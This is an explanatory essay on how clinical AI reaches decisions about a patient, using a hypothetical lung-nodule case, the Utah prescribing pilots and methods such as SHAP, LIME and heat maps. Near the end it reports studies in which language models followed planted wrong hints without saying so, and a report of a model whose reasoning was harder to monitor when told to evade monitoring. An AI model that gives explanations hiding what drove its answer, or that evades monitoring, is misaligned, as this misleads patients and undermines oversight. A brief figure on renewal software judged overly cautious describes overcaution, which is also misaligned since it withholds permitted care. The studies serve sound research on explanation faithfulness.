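# Explainability and patient control in clinical AI

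## Where software enters a medical decision

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses a patient's data, such as scans, blood results or written records, to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation about her. Most of it serves as clinical decision support, meaning a clinician receives the output and a person formally makes the decision. Care also requires the patient's informed consent, which is her voluntary agreement based on an adequate understanding of what she is agreeing to. Ethicists, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much she must understand about how the software works, and about whether explaining it gives her more say in her treatment.

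A hypothetical 62-year-old woman with a history of smoking has a chest scan. It shows a nodule, a small lump in the lung, that is 12 mm across and has spiky edges. Software that analyses the scan gives the nodule a score of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, above its alarm threshold of 0.5. The radiologist proposes a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of the nodule so that a laboratory can check it for cancer cells. The alternative is to repeat the scan in three months to see whether the nodule has grown. A biopsy can cause bleeding or a collapsed lung, and if the nodule is harmless, she will have taken that risk unnecessarily. Waiting avoids that risk for now, but if the nodule is cancer, it will have three more months to grow.

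### From the scan to her answer

The process starts with data collection. A patient has a scan, and someone records her age and smoking history. She can see this step and has some control over it. She can decline the scan, and she can correct a wrong entry, which matters if the software reads her record as well as the images.

The software then turns the data into a score of 0.55. The patient doesn't see this step unless someone shows her, and her wishes don't affect it. Whether the score raises an alarm depends on someone else's view of what patients want. Whoever set the threshold at 0.5 had already decided, before she arrived, how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more cancer. With a threshold of 0.6, the same nodule on the same scan would not have raised an alarm.

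The radiologist now looks at the images and the score. A nodule of that size and shape in a 62-year-old smoker is suspicious without any software, so even the radiologist may find it hard to tell how much the score added. The score is also weaker support than it looks, because the software worked from the same images and probably responded to some of the same features. A radiologist who abandons a correct reading of the scan because of the score shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence or one's own correct judgement. The patient sees no more of this than a line in a written report.

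The patient hears the radiologist's proposal. Her wishes can enter at this stage, but a lot depends on the order of the conversation. If the radiologist first asks whether she dreads the needle more than three months of not knowing, her answer can shape the recommendation. If the radiologist recommends the biopsy first and then asks for questions, she is left to accept or resist it.

The last step is the patient's choice. She can agree to the biopsy, choose the repeat scan instead, refuse both or ask for a second opinion. Formally, she has the most power at this step, but she can only use the information that reached her from the earlier ones. A patient who is unsure whether software was involved in her care is unlikely to ask how often it is wrong.

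### What a score of 0.55 means

Three measures describe how well such software performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of having the disease do have it.

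Lowering the software's threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, so it catches more cancers and raises more false alarms. Raising the threshold does the opposite. The patient most wants to know how likely she is to have cancer now that the alarm has gone off. Neither figure gives that probability, because it also depends on how common cancer is among the people the software examines. For example, a detector might have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% (made-up figures, not those of her software). If 100 of the 1,000 nodules it examines are malignant, it flags 90 of the cancers and 180 of the 900 harmless nodules, so only a third of its alarms are right. If 500 of the 1,000 are malignant, the same detector flags 450 cancers and 100 harmless nodules, so about 82% of its alarms are right.

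Calibration is closer to what she needs. If the software is well calibrated for patients like her, about 55 in 100 nodules with her score are malignant, and she can weigh that figure against the risks of the biopsy. If it is poorly calibrated, she learns little more from 0.55 than that her nodule scored above the alarm threshold. If she is told only that there was an alarm, she cannot tell her case from one with a score of 0.95.

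### From background scores to software that decides alone

Her case falls somewhere in the middle of a range. At one end are background risk scores, which a hospital's computers calculate from records without anyone asking about a particular patient. A program might rank everyone on a ward by their risk of getting worse, or pick out which smokers to invite for a lung scan. The patient may never learn that she has a score, but it can still affect her care by moving her up or down a list.

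The next point of entry is advice to a clinician about a particular patient. Her nodule software belongs here, and a clinician is free to disregard it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a case in which clinical staff seem to have disregarded such advice. Researchers in Copenhagen built a system that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it was faster than the dispatchers and had significantly higher sensitivity and similar, slightly lower specificity. In a randomised trial on live calls, however, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone. Hildt thinks one reason may have been that the alerts came without an explanation, so dispatchers could not judge whether they were right.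 She also points to the number of false alerts and to poor training, and no study has looked into what the dispatchers were thinking. The trial does establish that good software can leave patients no better off if it doesn't change the clinician's judgement.

In the most automated cases, the software's output takes effect without a clinician's judgement. Screening for diabetic eye disease is the established example. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina for blood vessel damage caused by diabetes. The software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to screen again in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs first. Software of this type is now common enough to need its own billing arrangements. In *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the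 law firm Holland & Knight lists retinal imaging AI among the services that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, proposed in July 2026 to move to a new payment track.

Software is also slowly entering prescribing. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reported that Utah had waived its requirements and that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene. The first company to benefit was Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression but is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician reviews every renewal in the pilot's first phase before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second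 phase, the software may send renewals to the pharmacist directly. A group of drugs can move to the second phase once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, if the office approves.

The authorised scheme allows software to renew prescriptions without a physician looking first, but it may not yet have done so for any patient. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, when physicians still review the software's recommendations. The software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest they asked for more information, though a second physician mostly thought the request unnecessary. Where the software declined to renew, physicians thought it overly cautious in 31% of cases.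 These results are decent, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. If the same rates held in the second phase, about one in eleven recommended renewals would go to the pharmacy without the request for more information that a first reviewer would have made.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an app from Nolla Health choose a first prescription. The patient scans her face and enters her medical history, and the app scores her acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), physicians review the prescriptions of the first 100 patients beforehand, those of the next 400 afterward on a weekly basis, and then a monthly sample of at least 10%. Holland & Knight explain that to move from one phase to the next, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians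 at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that its rules reserve for a doctor.

### Which decisions are automated

A decision is automated if the software's output takes effect for a patient before anyone with the power to change it has considered her case. By this definition, Nolla's first 100 prescriptions are not automated decisions, but the next 400 are. The weekly review may catch a bad pattern, and a physician may call a patient to stop a treatment, but by then she may have been using the cream for days.

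Every prescription renewal in Utah carries a doctor's name, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that a physician approves each one, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". A physician who approves only the protocol has made a decision about a class of patients. The patient then has someone to hold responsible if things go wrong, but no one who weighed her case and can explain the outcome. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) obliges the company to give users its name and contact details, disclose that they are dealing with generative AI, explain how it will use their data and tell them where they can complain. These disclosures do not include the reasons for granting or refusing a renewal. The patient can, however, ask for a human at any point without saying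 why.

Some decisions that people seldom think of as automated also meet this test. A specialist examines the patient when the eye-screening software finds damage, but when it finds none, it may be a year before anyone looks again, so the software alone settles the reassuring results. The same is true of a background score if staff open only the files of patients above the cut-off.

People still decide what happens to the woman with the nodule, since a radiologist read her scan and nothing happens until she agrees to it. European data protection law makes a similar distinction by singling out decisions "based solely on automated processing". Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that most clinical AI falls outside this category because a clinician formally decides. But that decision is mostly a formality if a radiologist orders a biopsy after every alarm,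 whatever the scan looks like.

### How many physicians use it

The best recent data for the United States come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which covered 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about their own practice, 72% used AI for at least one task, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives a figure of 81% because it includes the 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered. That uncertainty matters for patients too, since doctors can hardly tell them about software they don't know is running.

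Most of this use is quite different from the nodule case. The most common task was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% two years earlier. These figures are self-reported, and answers will differ between specialties such as radiology and psychiatry.

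The survey also asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on liability ranked first. New requirements to obtain patients' consent to the use of AI ranked second to last, and new requirements to tell patients about its use ranked last. This suggests that the desire to increase adoption is unlikely to create pressure to tell patients more. The ranking does not show that physicians think disclosure is unimportant, because the question was about trust and adoption.

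### Why the software is hard to explain

If the woman asks why her nodule scored 0.55 and not 0.3, there may be nobody who can tell her. A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, which can happen because of its size or because its owner keeps it secret.

Size is the harder obstacle. According to Ankolekar, the most accurate models produce their outputs through millions of interacting parameters (numbers the model adjusts as it learns from examples), and even their developers cannot fully trace how. Even if a manufacturer published every parameter, the radiologist would still not understand how the model produced its output.

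A rule that awards points for age, smoking, size and shape is simple enough for any radiologist to work through with a patient, but neither of them can do so if the company treats the rule as a trade secret. A regulator, a court or a hospital with a firm purchasing contract could make the company disclose it, whereas no order can make a very large model easy to read. Hildt reports that the scholar Jenna Burrell lists technical illiteracy as a separate form of opacity. An engineer may understand a model that a patient cannot, so opacity depends partly on who is examining the model.

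An opaque model can still be tested. Anyone with access to the model and enough scans with known diagnoses can measure its sensitivity, specificity and calibration without understanding its calculations. For a patient, a company that withholds its test results, or won't disclose whether it tested the software on people like her, may therefore be a bigger problem than the model's opacity.

### What she might want explained

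Ankolekar opens with a scene in which software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of malignancy and supplies a heat map, an image marking the areas that most influenced the result. The patient asks "why does the computer think it's cancer", and the radiologist realises that the answer isn't on the screen.

Answering this question may not help the woman with the 12 mm nodule choose. She could want an explanation of the model (why it gave this output for this scan) or of the decision (why the radiologist proposes a biopsy now when a repeat scan in three months is possible, and what part the score played in that). A full answer to one might not answer the other.

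Whether an explanation is useful depends on who needs it and why. The radiologist has to judge whether to trust the score in this case, and the hospital has to decide whether to keep using the software. An explanation that helps them may be useless to a patient deciding about her own lung. She may want to understand what she is consenting to, find a mistake, or have grounds for insisting on the repeat scan. Would the same explanation serve all of these purposes, and does she need one from the software for any of them?

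## Ways of explaining what a model does

An interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings explain its output. An opaque model needs a post hoc explanation, which a second method produces afterwards. That method may divide the model's score among the inputs, highlight the parts of a scan that influenced the score, find a change to the inputs that would have altered it, or relate the case to similar past patients or to concepts doctors already use.

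*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) requires an explanation to describe the model's behaviour accurately and to be easy for people to understand. These requirements conflict when a model has millions of parameters, because any description short enough to read leaves things out.

### A formula she could check by hand

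Suppose the woman's score of 0.55 had come from a short formula and not from an opaque image model. A radiologist measures the nodule, judges whether its edge is spiky and notes whether she has smoked. The formula (invented, and shorter than a real one would be) then gives the log-odds of cancer:

log-odds = −4 + 0.2 × diameter in mm + 1 if spiky + 0.8 if smoking history

The odds are the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and higher values mean a higher probability. To convert the log-odds to a score between 0 and 1, the software computes 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). Her nodule is 12 mm across and spiky, and she has smoked, so her log-odds are −4 + 2.4 + 1 + 0.8 = 0.2, which gives a score of 0.55.

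Nobody needs a second method to explain this score. The woman can redo the sum, and if someone has entered her diameter wrongly, she can work out how much the mistake changes her score. Decision trees, flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, are readable in the same way. The explainable boosting machine is more flexible. It replaces each fixed weight with a curve that a doctor can inspect, so an increase from 5 to 10 mm can count for more than an increase from 20 to 25 mm. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) tested it on health records, among other models, in *Explainability in action*.

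Readable formulas still have limits. This one shows how the software calculated the score but not why a millimetre should be worth 0.2. That number came from fitting the formula to past patients, and if they were unlike her, the formula will be wrong for her even though it is easy to read. It also needs named inputs, so someone has to decide whether the edge counts as spiky, and two radiologists may disagree. An image model works from the whole scan and can pick up patterns that nobody has named, which is a large part of its appeal in radiology. A decision tree with a thousand branches is also no easier to follow than an opaque model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin nevertheless argues that high-stakes decisions should rest only on interpretable models.

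### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution methods give each input in a patient's data a number for how far it pushed the model's output up or down. The best known, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), adapts a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

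The calculation starts from the model's average output over a comparison population. It then fills in the patient's own values one at a time and records how much each one moves the output. The size of a move can depend on which values are already in place, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

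N is the set of all n features, S is any group of features without i, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the patient's values and the rest vary as they do in the population. The last bracket is the change in v when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula shrinks to

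φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

which is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the population average. The order no longer matters, because a linear model only adds. Suppose that the average nodule in the comparison population is 7 mm across, that 20% of nodules are spiky and that half of the patients have smoked. The baseline log-odds are then −4 + 1.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = −2.0, which corresponds to a score of 0.12. Her contributions are:

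| Feature | Her value | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 12 mm | 7 mm | 0.2 per mm | 0.2 × (12 − 7) = 1.0 |
| Spiky edge | 1 (yes) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 |
| Smoking history | 1 (yes) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 |

The three contributions add up to 2.2, which takes the log-odds from −2.0 to her 0.2. Simple addition like this works only on the log-odds scale. On the 0-to-1 scale, starting from a patient with average values, the spiky edge raises the score by 0.11 if we fill it in first and by 0.20 if we fill it in last. SHAP handles such differences by averaging over the possible orders.

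Independence is a strong assumption, because large nodules may well be spiky more often than small ones. If they are, the diameter of her nodule already gives some information about its edge, and the analyst has to choose whether to fill in the missing edge value from all patients or only from those with nodules of a similar size. Both methods are called SHAP, but they can divide the credit differently.

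LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the opaque model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the patient's original data counting most. The simple model's weights are the explanation. Because LIME draws the altered copies at random, two runs on the same patient can rank the features differently, as *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* warns. SHAP's results can also vary, because with many features the software usually estimates the average from a sample of feature orders and comparison patients.

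The simplest version of LIME would roughly recover the nodule formula's weights: 1 for the spiky edge, 0.8 for smoking and 0.2 for each millimetre of diameter. It would therefore rank the spiky edge first and diameter last. SHAP ranks diameter first because the patient's nodule is 5 mm larger than average. Neither ranking is wrong, because LIME estimates how the score would change if her values changed, while SHAP measures how far each of her values moves the score from the average. A radiologist who doesn't know which method produced a ranked list could easily misread it.

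### Why a contribution is not a cause

The nodule's 12 mm diameter contributes the most to her score, but a large diameter doesn't cause cancer. If the nodule is malignant, the cancer made it grow and probably gave it the spiky edge as well. The contributions describe how the inputs lead to the score, not what caused the disease.

The 0.4 for smoking measures its contribution to her score relative to the comparison group, not the harm smoking has done to her, even though smoking does cause lung cancer. Suppose the hospital instead compares her with people in a screening programme that invites only smokers, and the other averages stay the same. The average for smoking history is now 1, so smoking's contribution is 0.8 × (1 − 1) = 0, although her lungs, her past and her score have not changed. A report that smoking contributed nothing would be correct about her score relative to that group,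 but it would badly mislead her about her health.

### Heat maps

Heat maps apply feature attribution to images, usually with the warmest colours on the areas that did most to raise the model's score. The most common method for medical images is Grad-CAM. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) applied it to a network that reduces each chest X-ray to a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, which record how strongly different learned patterns appear there. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by how much the score would rise if that pattern were stronger, adds up the weighted numbers in each cell, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the X-ray.

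Another method is occlusion. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) blurred a 12.5 mm window on a mammogram, moved the window across the breast in 6 mm steps and recorded how far the malignancy score dropped at each position.

Both methods show which part of the image influenced the model, but not which features of that part mattered. If a warm patch covers the woman's nodule, the model may have responded to its size, its edge or its texture. The Grad-CAM cells in Jaheen's study were about 6 mm wide, so her nodule would span two cells, too few to separate the edge from the middle. A patch over the nodule is still some evidence that the model didn't respond to something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the image.

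The highlighted patch often misses the finding. In Chapagai and colleagues' study of 520 findings from Stanford, the maps' hottest point fell inside the area outlined by radiologists 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for another. Other radiologists who marked a single point for each finding hit the area 88.8% of the time. In Jaheen's study, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of mammograms of less dense breasts and 44% of mammograms of dense breasts, where cancers are harder to see. Much of that gap arose because cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located poorly.

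A map can miss a cancer because the network gave the cancer little weight. Jaheen also replaced each cancer with surrounding tissue and measured how far the score fell compared with replacing other areas. The networks relied less on the cancer in dense breasts. Where a network barely used the cancer, a map that pointed elsewhere may have accurately explained a poorly founded score.

Chapagai and colleagues tested one version of the idea that a radiologist could use the map to tell when the software is wrong. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the margins of the image, and checked whether that separated correct alarms from false ones. A useless measure would rank a randomly chosen correct alarm above a randomly chosen false one 50% of the time. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the map measure did so 48% of the time for one network and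 52% for the other. The networks' own confidence, meaning how far the score was above the alarm threshold, did so 65% and 66% of the time.

At two hospitals in Hanoi, concentration became informative for one of the networks, but it was less useful than confidence. Keeping only the more confident half of that network's alarms cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, whereas keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50%. The relation was also the reverse of the one at the training hospital, where, among alarms of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often false. As a result, an error detector that the researchers had fitted at the training hospital did worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them.

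The measure is crude, because a map that highlights the wrong part of the lung still counts as concentrated on the chest. A radiologist would look more closely. But the researchers' explanation for the failure is convincing. A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, and the map highlights it as it would real disease.

### What would have changed the score

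A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have altered the output. The method takes the patient's data, the model and a target, such as "no alarm", and searches for a small change that reaches the target. We can do this by hand with the nodule formula. The alarm threshold of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and her log-odds are 0.2. Without the spiky edge, her log-odds would be −0.8 and her score 0.31. Without the smoking history, her score would be 0.35. Either change would have prevented the alarm, as would a diameter below 11 mm.

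Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered input, whereas most post hoc explanations are harder to check. The third counterfactual is also useful because it shows that the alarm depended on about a millimetre, and two radiologists measuring the same nodule could easily differ by that much. The list of contributions does not make this obvious.

All three counterfactuals are true, though, and whoever designs the software decides which one she sees. A rule to show the smallest change doesn't determine which one to show, because a millimetre of diameter and a smooth edge can't be compared in a common unit. For an image model, the method also has to produce an altered scan. If the nodule in that scan doesn't resemble anything in the training data, the model's output for the scan means little.

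The larger danger is that the patient takes the counterfactual as advice. If a clerk deleted her smoking history, her score would fall to 0.35 and the alarm would stop, but her nodule would be the same. Quitting smoking now would be good for her but would not change her score, because the formula counts past smoking. The score of 0.31 for a smooth nodule is not advice either. If the formula is well calibrated, about 31 in 100 patients with smooth 12 mm nodules and a smoking history have cancer. The figure does not estimate what would happen if someone changed her nodule. To choose between a biopsy and a repeat scan, she needs evidence about the results of each, which counterfactuals about the score do not provide.

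### Similar cases and clinical concepts

Example-based explanations compare the current patient with past ones. A neural network turns each scan into a long list of numbers, and the software finds the past scans with the most similar lists and shows them with their eventual diagnoses. A radiologist might see ten earlier nodules, six of which turned out to be malignant. This resembles how doctors learn from cases, and a patient can follow it without any mathematics.

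The network's measure of similarity may not match a doctor's, however. For example, two scans can have similar lists because they came from the same scanner. Ten cases are also too few to estimate the cancer rate precisely, since six cancers in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 30% to 80%. Most networks also do not use past cases when they calculate a score. For such a network, the ten nodules give the radiologist something to compare hers with, but they do not show how the model reached 0.55.

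Concept-based explanations use terms that clinicians already know, such as "spiky edge" or "contains calcium". In one design, a network first estimates these concepts from the scan and then calculates the score from them alone. This amounts to the nodule formula with software filling in the values. If the radiologist thinks the edge is smooth, she can switch the concept off, and the score falls to 0.31. Another design searches a trained network for internal activity that accompanies spiky edges and tests whether strengthening it raises the score.

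People choose the list of concepts, so the explanation will leave out anything the model relied on that isn't on the list. Even when the last step is a simple sum, the step from the pixels to a concept such as "spiky" remains opaque. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found signs in 51 studies that examples and concepts serve clinicians better than attribution does, but they call the evidence methodologically fragile. They also rejected 90 articles because no health professional had helped evaluate the explanations. Much of the research tests explanations against the model instead.

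### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines this as marking every region that substantially influenced the output and no others. An explanation can look sensible without being faithful. A radiologist will find a heatmap that highlights a nodule plausible because she would have looked there herself, but that is not evidence of how the model produced its output.

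In the best-known test of heat maps, published in 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. A network with random weights can no longer recognise anything, so its maps should look quite different. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, did not change enough to pass. These maps mostly trace whatever stands out in the picture. A bright, spiky nodule stands out from dark lung, so they would highlight the woman's nodule whatever the model had learned.

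Some methods still fail in recent tests outside medicine. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of plant disease, ran the check on 40 images of apple leaves. After the network's top layers were scrambled, SmoothGrad maps kept a correlation of 0.75 to 0.81 with the originals (1 would mean that the ranking of the pixels had not changed). In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which used everyday photographs, the correlation for another method stayed at about 1.00. Grad-CAM does better. When Chapagai and colleagues scrambled the last layer of their chest X-ray networks, the correlation fell to 0.03 for one and −0.13 for the other. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, passing the test rules out only the worst case, since a map can depend on what the model learned and still be of no use. Chapagai and colleagues' maps passed but did not reveal the false alarms.

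Deletion tests are more direct. *Soft-CAM* (2025), a paper on medical image networks with built-in explanations, covers the patches that the map ranks highest, one by one, and records how fast the model's confidence falls. It should fall quickly if those patches mattered. Jaheen found in a similar test that, for 94% to 99% of mammograms, removing the highest-ranked pixels first lowered the score more than removing the lowest-ranked first. So the maps were at least partly faithful to the model, including many that missed the cancer.

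However, the result depends on how the regions are deleted. Poolpol and colleagues compared heat map methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they painted the chosen regions black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random choice of regions scored 0.355 (lower is better), so the test hardly separated a good map from a meaningless one. When they instead made the network ignore the regions, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random choice 0.512. Black squares do not occur in real scans, so the network probably reacted to the squares themselves. The classifier was right only 57% of the time and the study used a single dataset, so its ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere, but the problem with black squares probably does. A manufacturer who reports that its heat maps passed a deletion test should therefore say how it deleted the regions.

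For tables of patient data, researchers often check whether an explanation reproduces the model's score. Qureshi and colleagues did this on four public health datasets, using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. SHAP's contributions added up to the score exactly, while LIME's simple model was less accurate and varied more between patients. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* repeats a common argument that post hoc methods can never be completely faithful, because then they would equal the original model. SHAP's exact sums answer part of this argument, since an explanation of a single output doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. But adding up correctly is a weak test, because infinitely many sets of contributions would pass it. The woman's contributions of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 add up to 2.2, and so would 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1. Shapley's rules select one division because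 it treats the features even-handedly, but one can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that it describes what the model did.

Researchers also compare the methods with one another. Qureshi and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP agreed more than the other pairs they compared, though how much depended on the dataset. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature among the patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses. It found almost no agreement, with a highest correlation between any two methods of 0.11. Some disagreement is expected because permutation importance concerns accuracy across all patients, while LIME and SHAP explain the output for one patient. Chapagai and colleagues also found disagreement on images. For one network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely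 agreed on which maps concentrated on the chest (0.66 to 0.79), but LIME agreed much less with either (0.06 to 0.45).

Agreement between two methods would not prove much either, because both can miss the same things. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a study of radiotherapy risk in breast cancer, therefore tests separately whether the features that the methods pick out influence the prediction. If two methods rank the woman's features differently, a hospital that shows her only one ranking has chosen her explanation for her, probably without knowing it.

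### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can give reasons for their own answers, and many write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer. A model generates these reasons in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match what determined the answer. To a patient, they can still look like the best explanation available, because they are in ordinary words and she can ask follow-up questions.

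*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On the original questions, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. The researchers then added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. When a model switches to the hinted answer and justifies it on medical grounds alone, its explanation omits the reason it switched.

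This could easily happen to the woman with the nodule. She might paste her scan report into a chatbot and add that her cousin, a nurse, is sure it is nothing. If the chatbot then recommends waiting, the cousin's opinion may have changed its answer, even though its explanation mentions only the nodule's size. She could ask again without the remark and see whether the answer is different.

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked the models to quote the part of the question behind each reasoning step, then blacked out one quoted part at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the stated steps often didn't drive the answer. I'm less persuaded by this result than by the one with hints, because a sound diagnosis often rests on several findings and would survive the loss of any one.

 

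Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, instead changed the medical facts in exam questions, for instance by replacing "acute" with "chronic" or "reports fever" with "does not report fever". They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. Across 11 open models, the reasoning didn't mention the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness, and the model still reasoned about the acute form.

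Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and agreed that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was often reasonable. A model might also have taken the new fact into account without mentioning it. Cases in which the answer changed but the reasoning never mentioned the edit are more troubling, and by subtraction they make up about 17% of the total. Xu and colleagues also cut the reasoning short or deleted and altered steps in it. For 11 of the 14 models in this test, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points.

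Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what did drive the answer, and note that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the answer. Their open models were small and all the questions were multiple choice, so the percentages may not carry over to the newest systems or to a conversation with a patient. Newer models are not necessarily easier to check, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was less monitorable than its predecessor's, meaning that an observer reading it was less able to detect misbehaviour. This finding was based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

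Language models can also explain the output of other software. Paterakis and colleagues propose using them to turn technical results into explanations suited to each reader. A hospital could give a language model the woman's SHAP contributions and ask for a paragraph in plain English. Errors can enter when SHAP divides up the score and again when the language model puts the numbers into words. For example, the language model could turn "Smoking history: +0.4" into "your smoking has raised your risk of cancer". The sentence is easier to read, but it changes a comparison with other patients' scores into a claim about the effect of smoking on her lungs.

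## Does medical AI have to be explainable?

Clinicians already use opaque models, and the post hoc explanations that accompany them can misrepresent how the models work or be easy to misread. Some ethicists conclude that such models should not guide care, while others think that good test results are enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

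### The argument for necessity

We can set out the core of the case for explainability as three premises and a conclusion:

Premise 1: A clinician must be able to justify what she recommends.

Premise 2: Justifying a recommendation requires reasons.

Premise 3: An opaque model supplies no reasons for its output.

Conclusion: An opaque model should not guide care.

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), by Julia Amann and colleagues, makes a broader case from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives. By their definition, which Hildt quotes, a system is explainable if a person can reconstruct why it made a given prediction. An engineer may need to do this to repair the software, and a doctor who disagrees with a prediction may need to do it to find out whether the prediction is wrong. Blackman and Veerapen also quote a legal worry that doctors who cannot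 examine how the software reached its output may follow it dogmatically, because that protects them from blame.

Few people dispute that clinicians must justify their recommendations. Even Durán and Jongsma (2021), who defend opaque models in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, hold that a physician must not give a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to help.

The word "reasons" is also ambiguous. The radiologist could tell the woman that her nodule is large and spiky, which is a reason based on the nodule itself. If the software is well calibrated, the radiologist could also tell her that about 55 in 100 nodules that score 0.55, as hers did, are malignant. That is a reason too, but it comes from the software's record and would be the same for every patient with that score. If only the first kind of fact counts as a reason, an opaque model supplies none, but it is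 doubtful that justification always requires reasons, since doctors routinely justify decisions by trial results and test accuracy. If the software's record also counts, justification requires reasons, but a well-tested opaque model supplies one. The argument needs a single meaning of "reasons" that makes both premises true, and neither of these does.

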